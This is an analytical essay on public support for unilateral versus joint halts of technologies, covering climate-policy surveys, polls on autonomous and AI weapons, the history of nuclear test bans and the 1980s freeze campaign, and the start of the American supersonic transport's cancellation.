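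They also ran their own survey of 708 American adults, recruited online. Each person said what the United States should do about its fossil fuel use in five situations, ranging from a large increase by most other countries to a large decrease. Answers ran from −100 (greatly increase use) to 100 (greatly reduce it). Because everyone answered all five questions, the survey shows whose answers changed from one situation to another.

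The average among Americans was 53 when other countries kept their use at current levels, and it didn't fall when those countries increased their use. It rose to 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones.

The average stayed steady, but news that others were continuing weakened support for restraint among some people and strengthened it among others. When other countries went from no change to a small increase, 7 percent of respondents wanted less restraint from the United States and 9 percent wanted more. One person who wanted more said the country should make large cuts to offset the increase elsewhere.

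About 55 percent gave the same answer in all five situations, including 11 percent who always wanted no change and about 43 percent who always wanted the same cut. The sample was unusually liberal, with 53 percent Democrats and 25 percent Republicans. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to ignore what other countries did, but 47 percent of Democrats always wanted a large cut, compared with 19 percent of Republicans. A person whose preference doesn't depend on rivals may firmly support restraint or firmly oppose it.

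Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer used survey experiments in the United States and China to test whether a rival that breaks a promise to cut emissions provokes more anger than one that never promised. The title of their 2019 paper states their finding: *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*. Their later experiments in the same two countries, reported in *Domestic provision of global public goods* (2022), slightly qualify this result. Support for climate policy at home rose when people learned that other countries were cutting emissions, as in the American survey. When other countries were increasing emissions, the reaction depended on which countries they were.

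Governments often try to encourage other countries to do more by offering to do the same in return. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments on such offers in ten major emitting countries. Only unconditional pledges increased support abroad for ambitious climate policy. If the same holds for halting a technology, a government that announces "we will halt if you will" may persuade few of its rival's citizens to support a halt, though the offer could still lead to a deal between the two governments.

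### Free-riding or conflict at home

American politicians have demanded reciprocity much more than American voters have. In 1997 the Senate resolved that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that did not also bind developing countries. President George W. Bush later criticized the Kyoto Protocol partly on the same grounds. Tingley and Tomz summarize nine surveys from 2002 to 2013 in which about 80 percent of Americans with an opinion wanted the country to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did. Only 9 percent wanted cuts only if developing countries such as China and India made them too.

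*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, 2020) offers an explanation. Most theories treat climate policy as a free-rider problem, in which each country hopes to benefit from others' cuts without paying for its own. The paper found little evidence that this drives what governments do. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and whether or not a treaty existed to discourage free-riding. The paper argues that the main struggle is within each country, between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies and their workers. On this view, "others won't stop" is often a useful argument for the losers, who would oppose climate policy just as strongly without it.

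Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied in 2023 that a country's indifference to what others do is not evidence against free-riding. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to each of ten countries, including itself. The country loses 7 by cutting, whether or not the other nine cut, so it never cuts. If all ten cut, each would gain 20. Free-riding alone prevents the cuts, even though each country ignores what the others do.

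The reply also limits what opinion surveys can settle. If surveys find that the public would act whatever others do, that is good evidence that voters aren't the ones insisting on reciprocity, but their government may still have an incentive to free-ride.

### Building weapons because others do

Autonomous weapons, which critics call killer robots, can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. In a 2013 survey, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a majority of Americans opposed them. Supporters of a ban saw this as evidence that the weapons offend the "public conscience", a standard in the laws of war for cases no treaty covers.

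*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) tested how firm opposition to autonomous weapons was. Among Americans given no additional information, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. Other groups read about circumstances that might justify the weapons, such as protecting American troops. Support for developing them was significantly higher among people who read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Horowitz told a student newspaper that moral qualms go away once people hear that adversaries already have the technology (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News).

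In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected to the experiment's design. She argued that it gave people reasons to want the weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. She thought it measured how far people will depart from their moral views when an expert invites them to.

Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure conscience directly. Carpenter had already found opposition, so he tested arguments in favor to see whether that opposition would hold. He added that most people know little about the subject, so politicians' arguments will shape their views in any real debate. Both points are reasonable. The experiment doesn't show how a balanced debate would change opinion, but it does show that one argument governments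 are sure to use is effective. His respondents were a convenience sample, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages.

Gallup later found a similar change in a larger survey of 3,128 American adults, conducted in April and May 2025 and reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The headline mentions China, but the survey question was about other nations in general. At first, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it, according to Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent if other nations developed them first.

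If nobody turned against the weapons on hearing that others had them, 32 percent of Americans supported a halt unconditionally and another 16 percent supported one only while other nations held back. Two-thirds of opponents therefore did not change their minds. But opponents had started at only 48 percent, so losing the other third gave supporters of the weapons a majority.

DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were developing them or that allies were. An ally's weapons pose little threat, so fear of a rival isn't the only possible reason for the increase. Learning that another country is building the weapons may make them seem more acceptable, or make refusing to build them seem pointless. The same survey found that competition from other countries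 had no effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people who wanted to keep up with rivals could still want everyone to stop.

The kind of enemy may have little effect on public support for using autonomous weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support was about the same whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive than the others.

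*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention got the lowest rating in all nine countries, but its average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The survey described this system as defensive, and an offensive one might well have rated lower.

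People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, contrary to the researchers' prediction. One explanation they suggest is that people who consider AI dangerous don't want their country to be without it when others have it. Their other results give this idea mixed support. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more favorable to military AI. But so were people with more confidence in international rules, who should feel less need for protection. The survey wasn't an experiment and didn't tell respondents what rivals were doing, so it can't show whether the explanation is right.

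In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue that how stable people's attitudes are depends partly on moral conviction. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no reason to change their mind when a rival builds one that does, but someone who mainly fears accidents may decide that falling behind is more dangerous.

### Support for a treaty and the response of governments

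The University of Maryland's public consultation surveys present the argument that enemies could exploit restraint before asking people for their decision. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. Respondents read arguments for and against a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons. One argument against it was that enemies using the weapons could gain the upper hand if the United States and its allies restrained themselves. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, while 74 to 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing.

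In the end, 74 percent wanted the United States to work toward the treaty and an international agency to enforce it, with little difference between Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent). Since 60 and 74 add up to 134, at least 34 percent must have found any given argument against the treaty convincing and still favored the treaty. Support was down from 81 percent in 2024. With a margin of error of 3 points, the drop is probably more than chance, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend.

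The 74 percent supported a joint halt, so the result doesn't show how many people would want the United States to refrain if Russia or China refused to sign. Someone who worries about enemies gaining the upper hand has good reason to want a treaty that binds them and an agency that checks compliance. Gallup's figures from the same year suggest that far fewer people would support halting alone. In that poll, 48 percent opposed developing AI weapons when the question didn't mention other nations, and 32 percent did when other nations had developed them first. Some of the gap between 74 and 32 must come from differences in wording and from the Maryland briefing, but the figures fall in the order one would expect if much of the support depends on other nations also stopping.

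In December 2020, Ipsos found that 62 percent of people surveyed across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21 percent supported it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded, paid for the survey. The campaign reported that majorities opposed the weapons even in countries with advanced militaries, including Russia (58 percent), the United States (55 percent) and China (53 percent).

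Several of these countries' governments have resisted a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and makes decisions by consensus. In November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States said they would not support negotiations on a new treaty, according to Amnesty International USA. An Ipsos poll the following month found majorities against the weapons in Russia, South Korea and the United States. The governments in favor of a ban were mostly those of smaller countries without major militaries (Horowitz 2021), which had the least to give up.

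The United States has been developing autonomous weapons under its Replicator program since 2023. The United Nations General Assembly has passed resolutions calling for further talks, including one in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but they are not binding. The United States and Russia both voted against a similar resolution in one of the Assembly's committees in November 2025. The expert group under the weapons convention had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. It worked by consensus, so a single major military power could block a text that most other countries wanted.

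### Whether the climate results apply to military rivals

Discouraging news lowered Americans' support for unilateral climate action by 12 points and their opposition to AI weapons by 16 points, but the difference in starting levels mattered more. Support for climate action fell from 72 to 60 percent and remained a majority, while opposition to the weapons was below a majority from the start, at 48 percent.

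But the two groups considered different situations. The climate respondents learned that their country was too small a part of the problem to solve it alone, while the weapons respondents had to imagine that other nations were already armed. The closest climate equivalent to the weapons scenario is the American survey in which other countries burned more fossil fuel, and average support didn't change there.

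There are good reasons to expect this difference. A country that cuts emissions alone still reduces warming slightly and gets cleaner air at home, and its rival's emissions harm it equally whether or not it cuts. A country that gives up a weapon alone may become easier to attack. In the two-country payoff model, the loss from falling behind is much larger for weapons. People can also respond to a polluter without polluting more themselves. Tingley and Tomz found considerable support for imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries and shaming them in international forums, especially when those countries were violating a treaty. Sanctions may seem a poor substitute for defenses when the rival is building weapons.

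The surveys also differ in wording, samples and years, which weakens the comparison. A better test would describe the same technology to everyone and randomly vary whether the rival's lead would be commercial or military. Until someone runs that test, the climate results are a reasonable guide to technologies whose main harms stay the same when a rival continues, but a poor guide to technologies that could decide a war. Advanced AI has features of both, so a 2018 experiment on a race between the United States and China is more directly relevant to it than research on emissions.

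## Nuclear weapon tests and the nuclear freeze

Support for stopping American nuclear tests was 64 percent in April 1957, when Gallup described a joint halt, and 28 percent a year later, when its question did not mention one. Between the two polls, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and, on March 31, 1958, announced a suspension of its own tests. Sputnik should have lowered support by giving Americans a reason to fear falling behind, while the suspension should have raised it because, for the moment, they would not be stopping alone.

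The best evidence on what caused the drop predates both events. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, a dissertation on American opinion and arms control, draws on a March 1955 survey in which interviewers asked the same people both questions. Asked whether the United States should continue or stop its hydrogen bomb tests, 80 percent said continue and 15 percent said stop. The interviewers then asked the 80 percent whether it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. Most of them, 50 percent of the whole sample, said yes.

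On these figures, about 15 percent of Americans supported a halt unconditionally, 50 percent supported one conditionally, 27 percent opposed even a joint halt, and 8 percent had no opinion. The split is approximate because Graham assumes that people who wanted to stop anyway would also have welcomed an agreement, and because respondents to the first question had to guess what the Soviet Union would do. Still, mentioning an agreement raised support by 50 points, from 15 to 65 percent. Support in Gallup's polls fell by 36 points between 1957 and 1958, so the change in wording could account for the entire drop even if Sputnik had no effect.

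Support for stopping nuclear tests was higher in 1958 than in 1955, which suggests that Sputnik did not turn many people against it. Support for a joint halt averaged 67 percent across the surveys that Graham collected from the 1950s and early 1960s, and it stayed fairly steady.

The Soviet suspension may explain some of the rise from 15 to 28 percent, but it seems to have persuaded few people. In the spring of 1958, Minnesota pollsters mentioned the latest Soviet proposal that all nations stop testing, then asked whether the United States should go ahead with its planned tests in the Pacific. Sixty-two percent said it should, 24 percent wanted to cancel the tests, and another 3 percent would have canceled them if they could be sure that Russia would keep its word. A year earlier, 87 percent of Minnesotans had said that the United States could not count on Russia to stop testing even if both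 countries agreed to, and to people who believed this, joining a Soviet suspension would have looked like halting alone.

### Fallout and the 1956 election

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. Graham disputes the claim, common in histories of the period, that fear of fallout then turned the public against testing and forced the government to negotiate. In April 1954, 71 percent of Americans wanted to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb tests already planned, and in early 1955 and 1956 at least 80 percent wanted testing to continue.

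The share of people who could explain what fallout was rose from 17 percent in 1955 to 56 percent in 1961. But in 1961 most people thought there was not yet enough radiation in the air to harm anyone, and only about 10 to 20 percent gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or sign a ban. When Gallup asked in 1959 for the most important problem facing the country, only 1 to 3 percent named nuclear testing.

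Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs. He seems to have meant a joint halt, as Steiner notes in *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, but he often failed to say so, and he relied heavily on the fallout argument. President Eisenhower answered that announcing a halt alone would be foolish, because the Soviets would make great advances while the United States stood still. Graham concludes that Stevenson presented a popular idea in its least popular form.

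On August 31, 1956, Eisenhower's own State Department had proposed something similar, a one-year halt to large tests that the United States would announce without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree. The halt would not have stopped any tests, because the United States planned none in the Pacific for well over a year. It was meant to embarrass the Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing. Steiner thinks Eisenhower would probably have announced it if Stevenson had not taken up the idea.

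The campaign also briefly made testing a partisan issue. Graham found little difference between Republicans and Democrats in most years, but a sharp one during the election and for about six months after it. College graduates followed the president's lead. They were less likely than other people to favor a joint ban until Eisenhower began to speak in favor of one in 1957, and more likely afterward.

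### A joint halt without a treaty

The administration's private polling had found that the public favored a test ban if the Soviet Union took part. Graham counts this as one of several reasons why Eisenhower moved toward a ban in his second term. By 1957 the United States knew it could test large devices underground, so it would lose less by giving up atmospheric tests. Lewis Strauss, the powerful chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, stepped down in mid-1958. Scientists also advised Eisenhower that instruments could detect underground explosions, though he learned only later that they had relied on data from a single series of tests.

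The Soviet suspension was already failing when Eisenhower announced the American one in August 1958. The United States and Britain had tested through the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September. All three countries then stopped in early November. They kept to this joint halt for almost three years, although no treaty required it and France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

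Graham considers the suspension a political mistake because, in his view, most Americans preferred to go on testing, which made it easy for opponents to attack. Military and nuclear officials wanted to resume testing, and by late 1959 so did the Republican politician Nelson Rockefeller and former president Truman. But in most of the polls Graham relies on, pollsters asked about American tests without saying what the Soviets would do, and during these years the Soviets had stopped testing. In March 1960, in the middle of the halt, 51 percent of Minnesotans polled thought it would be a poor idea to resume testing that year and 28 percent thought it would be a good one, which suggests a different conclusion from Graham's.

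Opinion had turned by the first half of 1961, when pollsters found majorities for new American tests even though the Soviets had not yet resumed testing. The wording of the questions had also changed. In 1960 interviewers asked about the advantages and disadvantages of testing before asking for a decision. In 1961 both the Minnesota poll and Gallup reminded people that the two countries had stopped testing in the hope of a permanent agreement and still didn't have one. That reminder probably made a halt sound like a failure, though another year of fruitless talks was also a good reason to think so.

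On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it soon set off 50 explosions in the atmosphere within 60 days. The United States resumed testing underground in September, and 89 percent of Minnesotans approved, up from 28 percent who had supported testing 18 months earlier. This rise is what one would expect if many people had supported the halt only as long as the Soviets kept to it.

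In November 1961, more Americans opposed than favored a return to atmospheric nuclear tests, even though the Soviets had already resumed theirs. By March 1962 at least 60 percent were in favor, and President Kennedy resumed the tests the following month.

### The 1963 treaty

Kennedy had hoped for a treaty that banned all tests, but in 1963 the Soviet Union still would not accept the on-site inspections that the United States wanted for underground tests. A private count also showed that a complete ban would fall ten votes short of the two-thirds it needed in the Senate. He settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on August 5, 1963. That month Gallup found 61 percent of Americans in favor of Senate approval, 18 percent against and 21 percent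 with no opinion, according to the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Most accounts credit the test ban treaty's approval to Kennedy's skill in winning over Eisenhower and the military chiefs. Graham adds that several polls released after the negotiators finished showed support of about 60 to more than 80 percent, which convinced hostile senators that they would gain nothing by fighting. If about a dozen others had joined the 23 senators who regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, they could have defeated the treaty. In return for their support, the military chiefs received a promise of more underground testing and of readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere.

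The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty constrained both superpowers, which had tested in the atmosphere the year before and now stopped. But it restricted weapon designers less than a complete ban would have, since they could continue testing underground, as the United States did until 1992. France and China refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither superpower withdrew in response, probably because neither France nor China was close to overtaking them.

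Graham suggests that Kennedy could have obtained more than a limited test ban. Kennedy's pollster and security staff learned how popular a joint ban was only after he had chosen the limited version, and some advisers believed he later regretted the choice. Graham's suggestion seems optimistic, because better polling might have moved some of the ten senators but would not have changed the Soviet position on inspections.

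The treaty became more popular once it was in force. In October 1966, 75 percent of Americans thought signing it had been a good idea and 8 percent thought it had been a bad one.

### American testing policy since 1986

Polls usually found large majorities in favor of banning the remaining tests: 75 percent in 1977, 69 percent in 1984, 85 percent in 1988 and 80 percent in 1994. In the list published by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, only the April 1958 question drew less than 60 percent support. It was also the only one about whether the United States should stop testing with no agreement in prospect. Almost all the public support recorded over these decades was therefore for a joint halt.

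In April 1986, when the Soviet Union had actually stopped testing, 56 percent of respondents wanted to match its suspension and 35 percent did not. Support was lower than for a negotiated ban in 1984 and 1988, perhaps because people trusted a signed agreement more than a promise that Moscow could withdraw. The 47 percent who thought losing nuclear strength posed the greater risk of war were more reluctant to stop than the 39 percent who worried more about the arms race, the Los Angeles Times reported.

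President Reagan maintained that the country's security depended on testing, and he declined to join the Soviet suspension of 1985. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. It had also stopped first in 1958, then resumed after the United States kept testing.

Congress halted U.S. nuclear tests in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had stopped testing. The law suspended tests for nine months, allowed up to 15 more by September 1996, and banned them after that, though even one test by another country after the deadline would lift the ban. President George H. W. Bush objected to the law but signed it because Congress had attached it to a spending bill he wanted.

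In practice, the United States showed more restraint than the law required. It never carried out the 15 tests the law allowed. President Clinton extended the suspension in 1993 on the understanding that no other country would test, then kept it in place after China tested that October. The United States had already conducted more than 1,000 tests, far more than China, so it had relatively little to lose by stopping while China continued. The legal ban lifted when India and Pakistan tested in 1998, but the United States still did not resume testing.

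In 1996, Clinton also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in October 1999. Steiner writes that opponents doubted the United States could detect cheating by others or keep its own weapons reliable without testing them. The halt has since depended mainly on each president's decision to continue it.

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people took this to mean nuclear explosions, and others took it to mean missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle what the order meant.

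Experts warned that full American tests would lead other countries to test too and give them a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge (Losey 2025, *Experts*). By this argument, a halt that others also observe benefits the country with the most data because it preserves that country's lead, whereas the usual fear is that halting helps rivals.

The condition in Trump's order also requires knowing what other countries are doing. The United States has determined that China carried out a "decoupled" nuclear test in June 2020, meaning one inside a large underground chamber that muffles the shock. On September 30, 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of such tests, according to NNSA (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel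 Conventionally*, describes the Chinese testing as alleged. If a rival can hide small tests, each government may believe it is the only one keeping to a joint halt.

### The freeze campaign

In 1980 the defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a much broader halt than a test ban. Under her proposal, both the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Campaigners called this a freeze because each side would keep the weapons it had but build no more. The proposal was for a joint halt from the beginning, and the campaign's standard text described the freeze as mutual and verifiable.

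On June 12, 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to support a nuclear freeze. That fall, about 18 million Americans voted on freeze measures in states and cities, and 10.7 million of them, or about 60 percent, voted in favor, according to Nukewatch's *New York City, 1982*. In November the measure passed in eight states, including California, Michigan and New Jersey, and failed only in Arizona.

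None of these votes could itself impose a freeze. California's measure required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials, asking them to propose to the Soviet Union a halt that both sides could verify. Michigan's and New Jersey's measures urged the federal government to pursue a freeze and spend the savings on civilian needs, so some people may have voted for the civilian spending as much as for the freeze.

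The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), written by opponents of the freeze, argues that a yes-or-no ballot could not capture voters' reservations. It suggests that many people used the measures simply to express a hope for fewer nuclear weapons, and notes that in many places no organized group campaigned against the freeze. This last point is a reasonable ground for doubt, because supporters of a proposal don't have to defend its weak points when there is little advertising against it.

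#### How support changed with the terms

In a 1982 New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent of Americans supported freezing US and Soviet arsenals at their present levels, but only 30 percent would support a freeze if it gave the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength (*US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1982). This 42-point drop is much larger than the 12-point drop in American support for unilateral climate action or the 16-point drop in opposition to AI weapons.

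But in this scenario the Soviets would have frozen too, so the poll shows that many people would refuse a joint halt that left their country behind. It doesn't measure how many would accept a halt while the Soviet Union kept building.

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* came closer to that question by offering 1,547 adults three main positions in the fall of 1982. More than half thought that the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets agreed to stop. Minorities wanted to stop even if the Soviets did not, or to continue whatever the Soviets did. As in 1955, conditional supporters were the largest group. Support for a joint halt was even higher among prominent people in government, business, the media and other fields, at four-fifths.

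The Heritage Foundation says two decades of polls showed that Americans opposed any agreement that relied on the Soviets to police themselves. The campaign's ballot measures were consistent with this, since they asked voters to support a halt with verification to detect cheating. Opponents replied that nobody could detect it reliably.

In November 1982 more than 100 countries voted for a freeze at the United Nations. NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* reported that the United States opposed it and the Soviet Union said it was in favor. The Soviet Union had offered, at least in words, to meet the American public's condition. The main dispute was over which side was ahead. Reagan's officials argued that the Soviets had built up a lead and that a freeze would make it permanent. A plurality of the public thought the two sides were about equal, according to the Chicago Council on Global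 Affairs, and for those people a freeze at existing levels would not have given the Soviets an advantage.

Some of the public moved toward Reagan after the votes. In a TIME poll of 1,019 registered voters in December 1982, 59 percent thought the United States had enough nuclear weapons, down from 71 percent in October. Thirty-nine percent agreed with Reagan's unsupported claim that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. Only 32 percent considered the campaign a genuine grassroots movement, down from 38 percent in June. None of these questions was about the freeze itself, but the answers suggest that attacks could weaken support for it.

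#### What Congress did

In August 1982 the House of Representatives replaced a freeze resolution with one that Reagan preferred, by 204 votes to 202. After the ballot measures passed and Democrats gained seats in the November elections, the House approved a freeze resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 to 149. The campaign had changed some members' votes, or at least helped to replace some members.

But the resolution set goals for negotiations that only the president could conduct. Under the version that failed in 1982, the two countries would have decided "when and how to achieve" a freeze, which would have let them put it off indefinitely. The Senate set a freeze proposal aside in October 1983, so the resolution never became law.

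The House could also stop a weapon more directly by refusing to fund it. Later in May 1983, it voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have blocked. In TIME's December poll, 51 percent of voters had opposed producing the MX and 35 percent had supported it. Some members evidently preferred to support a freeze in principle while still funding new missiles.

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defense against nuclear missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Graham argues that the proposal helped Reagan defeat the freeze. Most Americans had long believed such a defense was possible, so Reagan could respond to the fear of nuclear war with a plan that didn't require trusting the Soviets. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states.

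#### Whether the campaign had other effects

Several historians and activists credit the campaign with later arms control. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, emphasizes that most of the public and many religious, professional and labor groups supported it. *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of a history by Henry Maar, agrees with him that the movement significantly affected the Reagan administration's language and policies. A University of Notre Dame (2025) essay goes further, saying the freeze and disarmament campaigns of the 1980s helped end the arms race.

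The claim about language and policy is easier to accept than the claim about the end of the arms race. A president facing an election had good reason to sound more willing to negotiate. But Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985, and his concessions may also explain the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty eliminated a class of weapons but left both countries free to build others, and the halt that most Americans had supported never took effect.

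### How large a majority needs to be

Graham studied why some arms control efforts succeed and others fail. He compared more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 with government decisions in four cases: international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the test ban, the first agreements on missiles and missile defense, and the second round of missile talks. He found that public opinion was fairly stable once he separated questions about halting alone from questions about halting together. He also argues that it influenced decisions at every stage, from starting talks to carrying out an agreement. Other scholars had suggested that public opinion was too unstable to guide policy, or that the public merely followed elites.

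In his account, how much public support mattered depended largely on the size of the majority. He divides support into five levels. The table compares each level with a poll and what followed.

| Support | Effect that Graham expects | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Rarely influences decisions | 28% for stopping tests, April 1958 | The United States suspended tests that October |
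| 50–59% | A popular president can ignore it, at some political risk | 56% for matching the Soviet suspension, April 1986 | Reagan continued testing |
| 60–69% | Influences policy even against powerful officials | 61% for approving the test ban treaty, August 1963 | The Senate approved it |
| 70–79% | Makes the government act and deters opponents | 72% for a joint freeze, 1982 | No freeze |
| 80% or more | Sweeps all opposition away | 80% for a complete test ban, January 1994 | The president signed a treaty and the Senate rejected it |

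The thresholds fit two of the five examples. The freeze and the complete test ban are fairer checks on them than the 1963 treaty, because Graham based the thresholds partly on the treaty, and the other two came after the cases he studied. Both failed despite having more support than the treaty did in Gallup's poll.

The 1958 example shows how much the choice of question matters. Graham would not use the 28 percent who wanted to stop testing without any stated condition, because he attributes the negotiations to the much larger number who wanted a joint ban. But his explanation has a different problem, since 65 percent already supported a joint ban in 1955 and serious negotiations did not begin until 1958. Support averaged 67 percent over the whole period, yet the complete ban that many of those polls described never came.

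Polls on the same proposal can fall on different levels. In 1963, support for the treaty ranged from about 60 to more than 80 percent. Some of this variation depends on how polls count people without an opinion. Excluding the 21 percent who were undecided raises Gallup's figure from 61 to 77 percent, which moves the treaty up a level without anyone changing their mind. Because results vary this much, an analyst who already knows how a case ended can usually find a poll that fits the outcome.

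Graham could defend his thresholds against the example of the freeze by arguing that 72 percent overstates its support, because only 30 percent would have accepted a freeze that gave the Soviets an advantage. On this view, opponents only had to persuade people that the Soviets were ahead, and effective support was somewhere between the two figures. This is probably his best defense, but it means that the size of a majority predicts little until someone has tested how that majority responds to the opponents' main argument.

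The second defense is that only about half the public had heard of the freeze, compared with about 70 percent for the 1963 treaty. The third is that, according to Graham, influence also depends on how well political actors understand opinion and how skillfully they communicate, and he rates Reagan highly on both. These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to disprove, because one can nearly always say afterward that the losing side communicated badly. Reagan's personal popularity is a weaker explanation, because in December 1982 more Americans hoped he would not run again (46 percent) than hoped he would (39 percent).

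A simpler explanation is that these proposals needed different people to agree. In 1963 the president wanted the treaty, the Soviets had already signed it, and public support only had to help keep a third of the Senate from blocking it. In 1999 the president also wanted a treaty, but more than a third of the Senate opposed it. The freeze was the hardest to achieve, because its supporters needed a president who opposed it to negotiate it with the Soviet Union. They could vote him out in 1984, but most voters had other priorities or preferred his answer to the Soviet threat.

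## The American supersonic airliner

The American supersonic transport (SST) was an airliner designed to fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Its opponents only had to persuade Congress to stop paying for it, whereas supporters of the nuclear freeze needed a president to negotiate one. Congress stopped the funding in 1971, while Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144. The halt was unilateral, and the project's supporters constantly reminded Congress that the rivals were continuing.

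### A project to keep up with Concorde

Britain and France merged their supersonic programs in 1962. In June 1963, Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, and President Kennedy announced an American SST almost immediately, to maintain the country's lead in long-range aircraft. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history of the project, compares this rivalry to an arms race. Officials seemed to realize the technology was premature and might make flying more expensive, but they saw no way to escape international competition. The Stanford Research Institute, whose market estimates Kennedy used, had found no economic justification for the program.

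Kennedy told Congress that the project faced three main dangers: technical problems that engineers couldn't solve, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. It ran into all three. Boeing won the design competition with an aircraft whose wings swung back in flight, but gave up the moving wings in 1968 because the machinery was too heavy. The planned weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and a heavier aircraft makes a louder boom.

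An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays above the speed of sound, across a strip tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom as a sudden rise in air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's proposal described 1 psf as acceptable to the public and compared 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range. Boeing's final design would have produced about 2 psf while cruising and 3.5 psf while accelerating.

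The boom was also the first issue opponents organized around. In March 1967 William Shurcliff, who helped run a physics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. It grew to about 4,000 members, and newspapers widely reprinted Shurcliff's maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear regular booms.

By 1970 opponents were also objecting to airport noise and damage to the atmosphere. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had chaired a confidential review of the project for President Nixon, testified that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, warned Congress that exhaust from 500 SSTs and Concordes could eventually raise the amount of water vapor in the stratosphere by 50 to 100 percent,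 which might warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Scientists soon suspected that nitrogen oxides were a more serious problem than water vapor.

Train wanted these effects understood before any country introduced supersonic aircraft in large numbers. That was an argument for a joint halt, but Congress could control only the American aircraft.

### What people said about the boom

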